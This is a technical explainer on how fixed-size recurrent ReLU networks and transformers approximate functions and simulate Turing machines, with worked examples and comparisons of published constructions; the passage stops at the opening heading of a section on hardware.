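The output is s − a/2 + b, where s stores the estimate so far and a/2 − b is a scaled-down tent map. The units p and n turn x into its absolute value, which has the same square, and both return to 0 after the first update. Since the terms get smaller, the bend in the tent has to move, and c tracks its position by shrinking to a quarter of its value at every update. The unit e is always 1 after the first update and is used only to give c the right starting value.

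The first update loads x = 0.3. The table shows the next four.

| t | a | b | s | c | Output | Error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1/8 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 1/32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01875 | 0.10 | 1/128 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 0 | 0.09375 | 1/512 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

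After t updates, the error is at most 4^(−t)/4 for every x from −1 to 1. The graph of the output touches the parabola at every multiple of 2^(−t) and is straight in between, so the error is largest halfway between neighboring points. Each update halves the spacing and cuts the largest error to a quarter, which adds two binary digits of accuracy. According to the piece-counting argument, no seven-unit network can gain more than six binary digits per update in the long run.

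The same network handles a wider range, from −D to D, if it divides x by D at the start and multiplies the output by D² at the end. This makes the error limit D² times larger.

### Multiplying two numbers

An additive gate multiplies exactly, but only if one of the factors is 0 or 1. Two squaring networks can multiply any two numbers approximately, because

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

The two networks run side by side, and the readout subtracts one result from the other. This takes 14 units, and the error is at most 4^(−t)/2 for factors between −1 and 1. To multiply 0.8 by 0.2, the networks square 0.5 and 0.3. The square of 0.5 is exact after one update, so the remaining error comes from squaring 0.3. The successive estimates of the product are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15625 and 0.159375, approaching 0.16.

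### A clock that ticks at powers of two

To compute x⁴, a second squaring network has to square the output of the first. But the first network never finishes, because its output keeps improving. If the second network loaded this output only once, the error at that moment would remain in the result however long the second network ran. The second network therefore has to restart repeatedly, each time with a more accurate input and a longer run.

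Hutter and colleagues control these restarts with a clock of five units:

tick ← ρ(2·rise − 4·tick − 1)  
rise ← ρ(2·rise − 4·tick + 2·copy − one/2 + 1/2)  
fall ← ρ(fall/2 − one + 1)  
copy ← ρ(rise + fall − 2)  
one ← ρ(1).

The value of fall halves at every update, so it records how long the clock has been running. After each tick, the clock copies this tiny value into rise, which then doubles at every update until it is large enough to cause the next tick. This doubling takes about as long as the clock has already run. Counting the first update as step 0, the clock ticks at steps 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, always two steps before a power of two.

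Unlike a ring clock, which needs more units for longer intervals, this clock always has five units, but its values need more digits as the intervals grow. At step 62, rise is 2 and fall is 2^(−62). In double precision their sum rounds to 2, so copy becomes 0 and the clock stops ticking. By then, a network for x⁴ is already as accurate as double precision allows, but the theorem guarantees any accuracy only with exact arithmetic. Hutter and colleagues leave networks with limited precision for later work.

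### Feeding one network into another

One step after each tick, a large negative signal clears the second network. In the next step, gates load it with the first network's output at the tick. The second network then runs until the next tick, while the first continues without interruption.

For x = 0.3, the correct value of x⁴ is 0.0081. At step 6, the second network has run for two updates on the estimate 0.10 and outputs 0.025. At step 14, it has run for six updates on 0.09004 and outputs 0.00815. At step 30, after 14 updates on a much better estimate, its output is correct to eight decimal places.

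The size of the combined network is

units of the first + units of the second + 2 × (values passed between them) + 5.

Each value passed needs two gate units, one for positive values and one for negative ones, because a ReLU unit cannot hold a negative number. The network for x⁴ therefore has 7 + 7 + 2 + 5 = 21 units, where the last term is the clock. Combining two of these networks gives x¹⁶ with 21 + 21 + 2 + 5 = 49 units, and combining two of those gives x²⁵⁶ with 105.

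The construction reuses units to improve accuracy but not to carry out more operations. Each squaring network reuses the same seven units in place of as many layers as the accuracy requires. But the network for x¹⁶ contains four separate squaring networks, which all run at the same time, and each further squaring needs another copy.

### From powers to polynomials

A polynomial of degree N can contain every power up to x^N. The network computes these powers in stages, first x² from x, then x³ and x⁴ from x and x², then x⁵ to x⁸ from those, and so on. It multiplies each power by its coefficient and adds the results. The sum is valid only at the ticks, so another 11 units hold the latest value until the next one is ready.

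The complete network has at most 80N + 11 units. For x between −1 and 1 and t ≥ 16 log₂ N, its error is at most

A · 16N · 4^(−t/(4⌈log₂ N⌉)),

where A is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For degree 16, this means at most 1,291 units and an error limit that halves every eight updates. If A = 1, the error is below one in a million after 224 updates.

Deep feedforward networks also need layers in proportion to the number of correct digits. Fixing the weights, as Hutter and colleagues do, therefore slows the computation by at most a constant factor. The feedforward version, however, needs a new design for each tolerance.

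### Every continuous function with 5,320 units

Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as required. But the degree usually has to grow with the accuracy, and a network with up to 80N + 11 units would have to grow with it. To reach any accuracy, a fixed network must evaluate polynomials of higher and higher degree with the same units.

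A Turing machine given the digits of x could reach any accuracy by running longer, but a ReLU network cannot extract those digits from x. After any fixed number of updates, the value of each unit depends continuously on x, but the first binary digit of x jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 1/2. The usual tape encodings have gaps between all their values, so a continuous function of x cannot move from one value to another without passing through numbers that encode no tape.

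Abadie and colleagues therefore keep x as a real number instead of converting it into symbols. One part of their network simulates a Turing machine, and another is a small workspace of real numbers, including x. The machine reads its tape and sends commands, each of which applies a fixed linear formula or a ReLU to the numbers in the workspace. Because the machine never reads the workspace, it sends the same commands in the same order for every x, so no value in the network has to jump as x changes.

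The tape contains an endless list of polynomials that come closer and closer to f, with coefficients written as finite binary fractions. To evaluate one of them, the machine uses three numbers in the workspace: x, the current power y and the running total z. For each coefficient a, it replaces

(x, y, z) with (x, xy, z + ay).

For the polynomial 1/2 + x²/4 at x = 0.6, the coefficients are 0.5, 0 and 0.25. The workspace goes from (0.6, 1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), then to (0.6, 0.36, 0.5) and finally to (0.6, 0.216, 0.59), where 0.59 is the answer. The network only approximates the product xy, and the tape also specifies the required accuracy. The same multiplication routine computes every power in every polynomial, so the network reuses its units to perform more operations as well as to reach higher accuracy.

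As in Siegelmann and Sontag's original construction, each machine step takes four updates, and gates select one result from all the possible ones. A gate can block a value only if the value stays below a limit built into the weights, so the numbers in the workspace must stay bounded. But a polynomial's coefficients can grow even when its values stay small. The machine therefore scales each polynomial down until its coefficients add up to less than 1 in absolute value, evaluates it, and scales the result back up.

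The total of 5,320 units is a loose upper limit. The proof allows about ten units for every unit in the widest layer of the four-layer network it turns into a recurrent one.

For any one simple function, a special-purpose network is far better. The general network has up to 760 times as many units as the seven-unit network that squares numbers. For x², the general network guarantees an error below 6 × 10^−8 after 5,400 updates, but guarantees nothing before then. Its guaranteed accuracy then improves by one binary digit every 216 updates. The seven-unit network reaches an error below 6 × 10^−8 in 12 updates.

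### Where the network stores the function

Networks for different functions f differ only in their tapes and possibly in the limits in their gates, which depend on the largest value of f. Abadie and colleagues encode the entire infinite tape in base 4 as one real number among the network's fixed parameters. No weight is larger than 5(1 + M), where M is the largest absolute value of f, so the information is in the number's digits, not its size.

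Some networks of this kind must have irrational weights, whatever the construction. All networks with rational weights can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each converges to at most one function. There are too many continuous functions to number this way, so networks with rational weights cannot converge to all of them.

Martin Davis's objection to real weights applies here too, since setting the weight requires already knowing better and better approximations of f. For cos x, a program can generate these approximations, and the Turing-machine part could in principle run that program instead of reading a finished list. For most continuous functions, no such program exists. Double precision also holds only about 26 tape symbols, which is hardly enough for one polynomial. The networks of Hutter and colleagues do not have this problem, because a polynomial with rational coefficients needs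 only rational weights.

### How fast the error can fall

The network evaluates its polynomials one after another, so the time for the latest answer includes the time for all the earlier ones. If f is itself a polynomial and each round uses one more binary digit of its coefficients, reaching i digits takes time proportional to i², and the error at time t falls only like 2^(−√t). Abadie and colleagues instead double the number of digits each round, so all the earlier rounds together take about as long as the latest one, and the error falls exponentially. For a polynomial of degree N, the error is eventually at most 2 · 2^(−t/(72(N+1))).

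A second network of at most 6,700 units handles other functions using Chebyshev polynomials. The first two are 1 and x, and each later one is the previous one multiplied by 2x, minus the one before that. Sums of Chebyshev polynomials approximate smooth functions very well. Rewriting such a sum in powers of x would produce coefficients that grow exponentially with the degree, and scaling them down and up again would take too long. The network therefore computes the Chebyshev polynomials directly, using the same multiplication routine each time.

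The next table compares this network's errors with lower limits for networks of fixed size and bounded weights. It leaves out constant factors, and c stands for a positive constant that can differ between entries.

| Functions from −1 to 1 | Error after t updates | Lower limit for the hardest functions |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at most 1 | (log t)²/t | 1/t |
| Slope at most 1 and changing at a rate of at most 1 | (log t)³/t² | 1/t² |
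| All derivatives exist, and the nth is at most n! | 2^(−c√t) | 2^(−c√t) |
| All derivatives exist and are at most 1, as for sin x | 2^(−c√(t log t)) | 2^(−c√(t log t)) |

The lower limits come from metric entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify any function in a class to within ε. For example, if the interval from −1 to 1 is divided into 200 steps of width 0.01, a function with a slope of at most 1 can go up or down by 0.01 in each step. From a fixed starting value, this gives 2^200 functions. Any two differ by at least 0.02 somewhere, so no approximation can be less than 0.01 away from both. Specifying one of these functions to that accuracy therefore takes 200 bits, and in general the number of bits is proportional to 1/ε.

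A fixed network can supply this information only gradually, because the number of digits that matter in each weight is proportional to the running time. For functions in the first row, reaching an error of ε therefore takes time of at least about 1/ε. Making the answer ten times more accurate requires reading about ten times as much of the function's description from the weights. A polynomial has a short description, so the error in computing it can fall exponentially.

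### Fixed size but new weights

Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2023), in *On Enhancing Expressive Power via Compositions of Single Fixed-Size ReLU Network*, had already proved a theorem that fixes the network's size but not its weights. They apply a small ReLU network repeatedly to its own output. For functions of one variable, the network has five layers of at most 117 units. If the target function has a slope of at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, then 3r + 1 repetitions are enough for an average error of at most 6/r. With r = 600, 1,801 repetitions guarantee an average error of at most 0.01.

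The theorem provides a different g for each r. It does not guarantee that repeating the same g more often would reduce the error further, so the network still depends on the desired accuracy, as in the classical theorems. Hutter shows how to turn a recurrent network with several layers per step into a single-layer one by using one update per layer. This method turns g into a recurrent network of at most 585 units that takes five updates per repetition.

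The network g works like a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues divide the interval into short pieces. The first phase of repeating g finds the number of the piece that contains x, and the second phase outputs the value stored for that number. A ReLU network's output cannot jump between pieces, so it may be wrong in narrow strips between them. Limiting the error at every point means correcting these strips too, which requires a g with up to 4,096 units per layer.

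If each repetition had its own weights, the error would fall like 1/r² instead of 1/r. The number of available digits would explain this difference. If about r digits of each weight matter, a fixed number of weights supplies about r bits of information, while r separate blocks supply about r² bits. Sharing weights therefore reduces accuracy for arbitrary functions.

The theorem also covers functions of d variables, which Abadie and colleagues do not consider. For these functions, the error after r repetitions falls like r^(−1/d), so with ten variables, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many repetitions.

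Zhang and colleagues also trained networks to fit a complicated wave pattern in two variables, using a single layer of 100 or 200 units as g. With 100 units, the mean squared error was 0.0122 for one application of g, 0.0002 for two and 0.00001 for four. Each of these networks had about 10,500 weights. Applying 100 units twice gave an error 44 times smaller than applying 200 units once, with about a quarter of the weights. Reusing units clearly helped, but the researchers trained a separate network for each number of repetitions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a trained network would improve by running longer than it did in training.

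### Exact answers for whole numbers

When the inputs and outputs are whole numbers, a fixed network can give exact answers, and it needs more time only for larger inputs. As a simple example, two registers x and y can double a number:

x ← ρ(x − 1)  
y ← y + 2[ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)].

The expression in square brackets is 1 if x is at least 1 and 0 if x is 0. Starting from x = 3 and y = 0, the registers go through (2, 2) and (1, 4) to (0, 6) and stay there. The input needs no encoding.

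*Primitive Recursion without Composition* (Bournez, 2026) proves that the functions computable by repeating a fixed ReLU network with rational weights are exactly the primitive recursive functions, provided that the number of repetitions is itself a primitive recursive function of the input. The network starts from the plain input and zeros. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. Examples include addition, multiplication, powers and finding the nth prime number.

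In one direction, the proof translates a program with such loops into a single update rule, with gates that select the current instruction. One step needs repair because it multiplies a gate by the contents of a whole register, for instance to copy the register when a condition holds, and a fixed ReLU network cannot do this. Switching the gate from 0 to 1 would change the result by the register's full value, which can be arbitrarily large, whereas a change in the network's input can change its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The theorem still holds, because the program can instead change its registers by only 1 at a time, so the gates multiply only constants. Copying a register then takes a loop, but the running time remains primitive recursive.

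The other direction is easier. A program can calculate the updates of a fixed network one by one, and the number of updates is known in advance, so the result is primitive recursive.

Bournez also proves that these networks need something like the bend in the ReLU. Suppose a network had no activation function but could multiply its values, so that each update was a polynomial. To act as a simple clock, it would have to take a number C and output 1 until C steps have passed, and 0 from then on. Its output after n steps is a polynomial in C. This polynomial must equal 1 for every C greater than n, and a polynomial that equals 1 at infinitely many points equals 1 everywhere. But it must also equal 0 at C = n, so no such network can act as this clock.

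The limit on running time keeps the theorem's networks within the primitive recursive functions. The Ackermann function, for example, grows faster than any primitive recursive function. A fixed recurrent network can still compute it, since recurrent networks are Turing-complete, but no primitive recursive function bounds the number of updates it needs.

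## Do transformers become Turing-complete in the same way?

Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, can also simulate Turing machines, but in most of the proofs the tape is in the text that the model writes, not in the digits of a unit's value. A transformer works on a growing sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can use all the earlier ones at every step, while a recurrent network has to carry everything it will need in a hidden state of fixed size.

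### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a feed-forward network processes every token separately, and attention passes information from one token to another. For this, the layer uses fixed matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. The product of one token's query and another token's key is a score that measures how well they match. The token at position i then receives an average of the values at positions 1 to i, in which position j has the weight

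e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_i)),

where s_j is its score. This is softmax attention. Scores of 3, 0 and 0 give weights of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Many proofs use hard attention instead, which gives all the weight to the highest score and divides it equally if several tokens tie. Since queries and keys both depend on the input, attention multiplies changing values by each other, which an additive recurrent unit cannot do.

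### What a single pass can do

Each layer works on the results of the layer below. A transformer with 100 layers therefore performs 100 rounds of computation whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000, although each round takes more work when the input is longer. A recurrent network, by contrast, performs another update for each additional symbol.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and each input symbol swaps two of the cups. A finite automaton with five states can track the ball, so a small recurrent network can too. A fixed transformer probably cannot do this in a single pass for every number of swaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, made of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, can compute anything that a transformer with logarithmic precision computes in one pass.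 The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Tracking the ball is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, which theorists widely believe is larger than TC⁰. Parity is easier, because threshold gates can count the 1s.

Circuits have become the standard way to measure what transformers can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, say this is because a transformer's resources, such as its precision, correspond directly to a circuit's size, depth and gate types.

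### Writing tokens and reading them back

A language model generates text in a loop. It runs all its layers, selects a token from the top layer's output at the last position, appends the token to the sequence, and runs again with the same weights. The tokens it generates before its answer form its chain of thought.

A transformer runs all its layers again for each new token it generates. With 100 layers and 1,000 generated tokens, a result can depend on up to 100,000 layers of computation in a row, as in an unrolled recurrent network. Within a pass, information only moves upwards, so a result in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, far fewer than a typical hidden state, but attention also gives the model access to all the earlier tokens.

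### A Turing machine as a sequence of tokens

In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, each generated token represents one step of the Turing machine. It records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. The tape isn't stored anywhere, so the transformer has to compute from these records which symbol is under the head.

The machine in the following example flips every digit of a binary number and then adds 1, which is how computers usually change a number's sign. It moves right in the state "flip" until it reaches a blank. It then moves left in the state "add", replacing each 1 with a 0 until it reaches a 0, which it replaces with a 1 before halting. The input is 110, and the cells are numbered from 0.

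| Token | Cell under the head | Symbol there | Where the symbol comes from | State entered | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | input | flip | 0 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | input | flip | 0 | right |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | input | flip | 1 | right |
| 4 | 3 | blank | no earlier record | add | blank | left |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | token 3 | add | 0 | left |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | token 2 | halt | 1 | left |

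The tape now contains 010. To generate token 5, the transformer first needs the head's position. The head has moved right three times and left once, so it is at cell 3 − 1 = 2. But attention can only average the four moves, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. When the machine wrote token 3, the head was also at cell 2, but after only two moves, so the average was 2/2 = 1. The transformer has to treat 0.5 and 1 as the same cell.

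Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also computing 1 divided by the number of moves. The two pairs of numbers are then (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5), which have the same ratio. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that rescales vectors, removes the difference in size. It turns (x, y, −x, −y) into a vector of length 1 that depends only on the ratio x/y when y is positive, and this ratio is the cell number. For cells h and k, the product of these vectors is

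(hk + 1) / √((h² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if h = k and smaller otherwise. With the head at cell 2, tokens 1 to 4 get scores of 0.45, 0.95, 1 and 0.99. Hard attention therefore selects token 3, which recorded a 1.

If the machine had written to cell 2 several times, several tokens would have the same score, so the score includes another term that is higher for later tokens. Hard attention always selects a token, even if none matches, so the transformer also retrieves the selected token's cell number. If this number differs from the head's position, the machine has not yet written to the cell under the head, which still holds its original symbol. The feed-forward network then looks up the machine's rule for the state "add" and the symbol 1, and outputs token 5.

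In the original proof, the Turing machine has a separate read-only input tape and can have several other tapes, and the transformer needs only one token per machine step. The transformer uses hard attention that excludes the current token, and layer normalisation that can apply to selected parts of a vector.

### A log instead of a tape

Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network overwrites a symbol by changing a digit, which erases the old symbol. The transformer adds a token at each step and keeps all the earlier ones, so token 3 still records a 1 in cell 2 after token 5 has recorded a 0 there. The length of the sequence therefore depends on the machine's running time, not on the size of its tape. A machine that uses only ten cells for a million steps produces a million tokens.

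The steps also become slower, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. With one lookup per step, a run of 1,000 steps takes about 500,000 comparisons. A recurrent network does the same number of operations in every update, though on longer and longer numbers.

The transformer needs less precision because its numbers only have to identify positions. For a million tokens this takes on the order of 20 bits, whereas the base-4 stack needs two bits for every symbol on the tape. But the scores of neighbouring cells get very close. With the head at cell 100, the score for cell 101 is about 5 × 10^−9 below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10^−8 apart, so the two cells would get the same score.

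The transformer doesn't need the recurrent network's four-phase counter either. Finding the head, looking up the symbol and applying the rule each have their own layers, so the order of the layers determines the order of these operations within a step. The length of the sequence gives the number of steps.

### Two earlier proofs

Merrill and Sabharwal adapted their simulation from one by Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic. The earlier proof uses hard attention in an encoder–decoder transformer, which has one stack of layers for the input and another for the output. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, it also assumes a non-standard attention score, leaves out layer normalisation, and adds the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² to the vector at position i. The number i can grow without limit, which layer normalisation would prevent.

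Published comparisons differ on how much precision this proof needs. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) classifies the precision as unbounded, while *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives a number of bits proportional to log t for a run of t steps.

Satwik Bhattamishra, Arkil Patel and Navin Goyal found a shorter proof in 2020. Their transformer simulates a recurrent network of the kind that Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved Turing-complete. The transformer feeds a vector of exact numbers back into itself, instead of the token that a language model would feed back. The digits of those numbers store the tape, as in the recurrent network, so the proof requires the same unlimited precision.

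### How many tokens a problem takes

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it generates. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it with about t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that generates t tokens by storing the tokens and recomputing everything else. For an input of length n, this takes memory proportional to t + log n. It takes time of roughly t² + n² because each token attends to all the earlier ones.

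| Tokens generated for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those a Turing machine can solve with about log n cells of memory |
| About n | All those a finite automaton can solve, and at most those a Turing machine can solve with about n cells |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (P) |

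For an input of a million symbols, log n is only about 20, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem that so few tokens would help solve. With about n tokens, a transformer can track which of the five cups hides the ball by writing down the ball's position after every swap.

On an input of length n, a recurrent network with logarithmic precision has only about log n bits of memory, however long it runs. A transformer with the same precision gains memory with every token it generates, so it can solve every problem in P if it generates polynomially many tokens.

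### Counters instead of a tape

Real transformers use softmax attention, which never gives all the weight to a single token. This makes it difficult to find exactly the last symbol written in a tape cell. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by simulating a machine with counters instead of a tape. Softmax is well suited to counting because, when all tokens get equal scores, attention can compute the fraction of tokens of each kind. These fractions are all out of the same sequence length, so comparing two of them compares the two counts.

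Each generated token names the rule that the counter machine has just applied. To test whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine starts with their number and repeatedly subtracts 2. The current count is

(number of a's) − 2 × (number of "subtract" tokens).

For a string with four a's, the model writes "subtract" twice, which brings the count to 0, and then accepts. Attention recalculates the count from the sequence every time, so the model doesn't store it anywhere.

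Counter machines are Turing-complete but exponentially slow, like the counting network that Siegelmann and Sontag built in 1991. They also ignore the order of the letters, so this model cannot recognise palindromes, for example. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a fixed encoding of relative positions, which is the same for every simulated machine. The model writes filler tokens until the length of the sequence, written in binary, shows where a given letter occurs in the input. In aab, the letter a has the pattern 110. The first suitable length is 22, which is 10110 in binary and has the pattern after its first 0. An input of 30 letters needs over two billion filler tokens.

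The same paper proves that an idealised training procedure, which favours small and simple transformers, would find a model that works at every length. Jiang and colleagues also trained real transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking products, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7% for numbers in unary notation, which needs no positions. For binary numbers, it was 100% with the relative positions and 0% without them. These results support the prediction about positions, but they concern single tasks, not the universal construction, which would need more than 2^100 tokens for a binary input of 100 symbols.

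### Low precision and summaries

A simulation can use softmax attention without this slowdown if the model grows. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, again use tokens that record machine steps, but they write every position in binary, with one number of the vector for each bit. A million positions take 20 bits. The transformer then finds the latest token that wrote to a cell by binary search, which takes one layer per bit. Its depth and width are therefore proportional to log t, where t is the highest number of machine steps it has to handle.

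With binary positions, the highest attention score stays clearly above the next. If the gap between them is β, the weights of softmax and hard attention over n tokens differ in total by at most 2n·e^(−β). For a million tokens and a gap of 30, this bound is about 2 × 10^−7. Almost all numbers in the model are −1, 0 or 1, and after each attention step a small feed-forward network rounds any value within 1/4 of these to the exact number. Recurrent networks can repair stored bits in the same way. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for about 10^38 tokens.

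Their second construction also shortens the sequence. The model periodically writes a summary of the tape, the machine's state and the head's position, and continues from the summary alone. For a tape of s cells, the summary has about s tokens. If the model writes one about every s steps, the total number of tokens grows only by a constant factor, and the model never attends to more than a few times s tokens. To simulate the machine that uses ten cells for a million steps, the model attends to dozens of tokens instead of a million.

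Brösamle and Eckstein tested their theory by training small transformers to solve Sudokus with a standard search algorithm. A six-layer model learned to do this with summaries. Without them, it had low accuracy when trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made no visible difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem. This agrees with a theory in which longer sequences require a larger model rather than more precise numbers, though the evidence comes from only one task. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained on solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one million and nine million tokens each.

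### Why a fixed transformer falls short

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can write unlimited tokens. Rounding makes its position encodings eventually repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. For example, it cannot correctly add 1 + 1 + … + 1 for every number of terms.

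They also consider transformers with unlimited precision and ordinary softmax attention. Here the problem is dilution. Suppose that one token's score is 10 higher than all the others. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 2% among a million. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token of a sequence of length n, other than the last, changes the output of an L-layer transformer by at most

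C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the transformer. In arithmetic, a single digit can change the answer, so for long enough inputs the correct next token can no longer beat its rivals by any fixed margin. The theorem doesn't give a length at which a real model would fail, since C can be very large.

This result is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' proof, because their attention multiplies all scores by log n. A token whose score is 2 higher than the others then leads by 2 log n, and its weight approaches 100% as the sequence grows. Hard attention also avoids dilution. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether an unlimited-precision transformer with ordinary softmax attention could be Turing-complete if it needed no safety margin.

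### One transformer or one for each length

For fixed precision, the results are compatible because they differ in the order of their quantifiers, like the approximation theorems for recurrent networks. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that

for every Turing machine, for every limit on its time or memory, there is a transformer that simulates it up to that limit.

Qiao and colleagues rule out that

for every Turing machine, there is a fixed-precision transformer that simulates it without any limit.

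Cui and colleagues argue that only the second kind of statement should count as Turing-completeness. They count a construction as a family of different transformers if it needs growing precision or a growing context window, which is the stretch of text the model can attend to at once. This standard is stricter than the usual one for recurrent networks. Siegelmann and Sontag's network also needs more digits for longer inputs, but its weights stay the same. So do those of Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer, which therefore resembles one program running on increasingly large computers, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein's construction is more like a new program for each size.

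A deployed language model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed window. Cui and colleagues show that its computational power depends on what happens to text that no longer fits in the window. If the model replaces that text with a summary of limited length, the system is at most a finite automaton, because a fixed window can hold only finitely many different texts.

The system can do more if the text forms a queue, with the window at the front. At each step, the model reads the window, the system drops the first token, and the model's new token joins the end. The queue stays the same length as the input, and the system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to that length. A window of two tokens is enough for this. If each step can add two tokens, the queue can grow, and systems of this kind are Turing-complete.

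Qiao and colleagues' agent uses an external memory that can grow without limit. One fixed-precision transformer decides whether to stop, and another computes the Turing machine's next step. Simple tools copy text between the transformers and this memory. The transformers act as the machine's finite control, as a recurrent model does when it has an unlimited tape as a tool.

Qiao and colleagues compared such agents with single responses from three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. With 30 operations per expression, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions, they sometimes did no better or did worse, since every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. The experiment shows that dividing a long calculation into steps makes it more reliable, but a test with 30 operations per expression can't verify a theorem about calculations of unlimited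 length.

### Repeating layers without writing tokens

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers before it produces any output. In the notation of Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, the block F computes

h[r+1] = F(h[r]),

with the same weights each time. This is a recurrent network whose hidden state contains one vector for each token, so the state grows with the input. Unlike a chain of thought, the loop passes on whole vectors and doesn't have to compress each result into a token.

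Loops are especially good at work that can be done in parallel. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can simulate any finite automaton on n symbols in about log n loops. For the cups, the loops can merge the swaps in pairs, as a parallel computer can merge the updates of a linear recurrent network. Merging 1,024 swaps this way takes ten rounds, whereas the step-by-step chain of thought writes 1,024 tokens.

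*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives a matching upper limit. One loop corresponds to a circuit of constant depth, so (log n)^d loops correspond to a circuit whose depth is proportional to (log n)^d. A problem that requires deeper circuits therefore requires more loops.

Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues showed in 2025 that m loops can reproduce m steps of a chain of thought. But Le and colleagues point out that the construction also uses m additional token positions, wider vectors and more attention. The loops alone don't account for the construction's power, because the model also needs somewhere to store the results.

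Zhou and Lu combine loops with generated tokens. They start from constructions by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang, in which a transformer with fixed precision uses its context window as a queue. At each step, the simulated machine removes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the rear. Li and Wang's transformer generates one token for each step, while Zhou and Lu's model does L steps in L loops and writes only the last result.

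In Zhou and Lu's example, the queue has seven symbols and each token stands for three steps. The symbol at the front joined the queue six steps earlier, or exactly two tokens. A loop can only read values that the same loop stored at earlier tokens. This works here because six is a multiple of three, so each loop needs a value that the same loop stored two tokens earlier. For other numbers of loops, they adjust the lengths of the queues.

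With L loops, the model writes 1/L as many tokens and attends to a window 1/L as long. This saves no computation or memory, because the model runs the block just as often and stores just as many values. The number of visible tokens therefore need not reflect how many sequential steps a model has taken. The proof assumes that the stored values contain the input at the start, and Zhou and Lu do not show that reading a prompt in the ordinary way would produce those values.

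### Program, memory and clock

The next table compares where each construction stores the simulated machine's rules, its data and its place in the schedule. If the simulated machine is universal, the weights contain only that machine's rules, and the program is part of the input.

| Construction | Program | Memory | Clock | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag | Weights of the product units | Digits of two units | Four-unit counter | Precision |
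| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Weights of the simulated recurrent network | Digits of a vector that the model feeds back | One pass per network update | Precision |
| Pérez and colleagues | Feed-forward layers | Record of all steps | Position numbers | Sequence and precision |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Feed-forward layers | Tokens that record each write | Order of the layers and length of the sequence | Sequence and precision |
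| Jiang and colleagues | Feed-forward layers | Number of tokens of each kind | One token per counter step | Sequence (exponentially) and precision |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Feed-forward layers | Latest summary and the tokens since | Binary position numbers | Window and model size |
| Li and Wang | Feed-forward layers | Queue in the context window | Fixed distances between tokens | Window |
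| Zhou and Lu | Feed-forward part of the looped block | Values stored by each loop at each token | Loop number and token position | Window or number of loops |
| Agent of Qiao and colleagues | Weights of the two transformers | External memory | Outer loop that calls the transformers | External memory |

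## Has the reuse of units over time been built in hardware?

Ordinary processors reuse their circuits all the time, but physical neural networks, which compute with light, magnets or analogue circuits, usually have a separate device for each unit and each weight. These devices are hard to build in large numbers. According to *ReLaX-Net* (Tsuchiyama, Röhm and colleagues, 2025), no demonstrated physical network has even a million trainable parameters, while digital language models have hundreds of billions. But many of these devices are very fast, so engineers can use fewer of them for longer. In the extreme case, a single device does the work of hundreds of units.

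### One element and a delay loop

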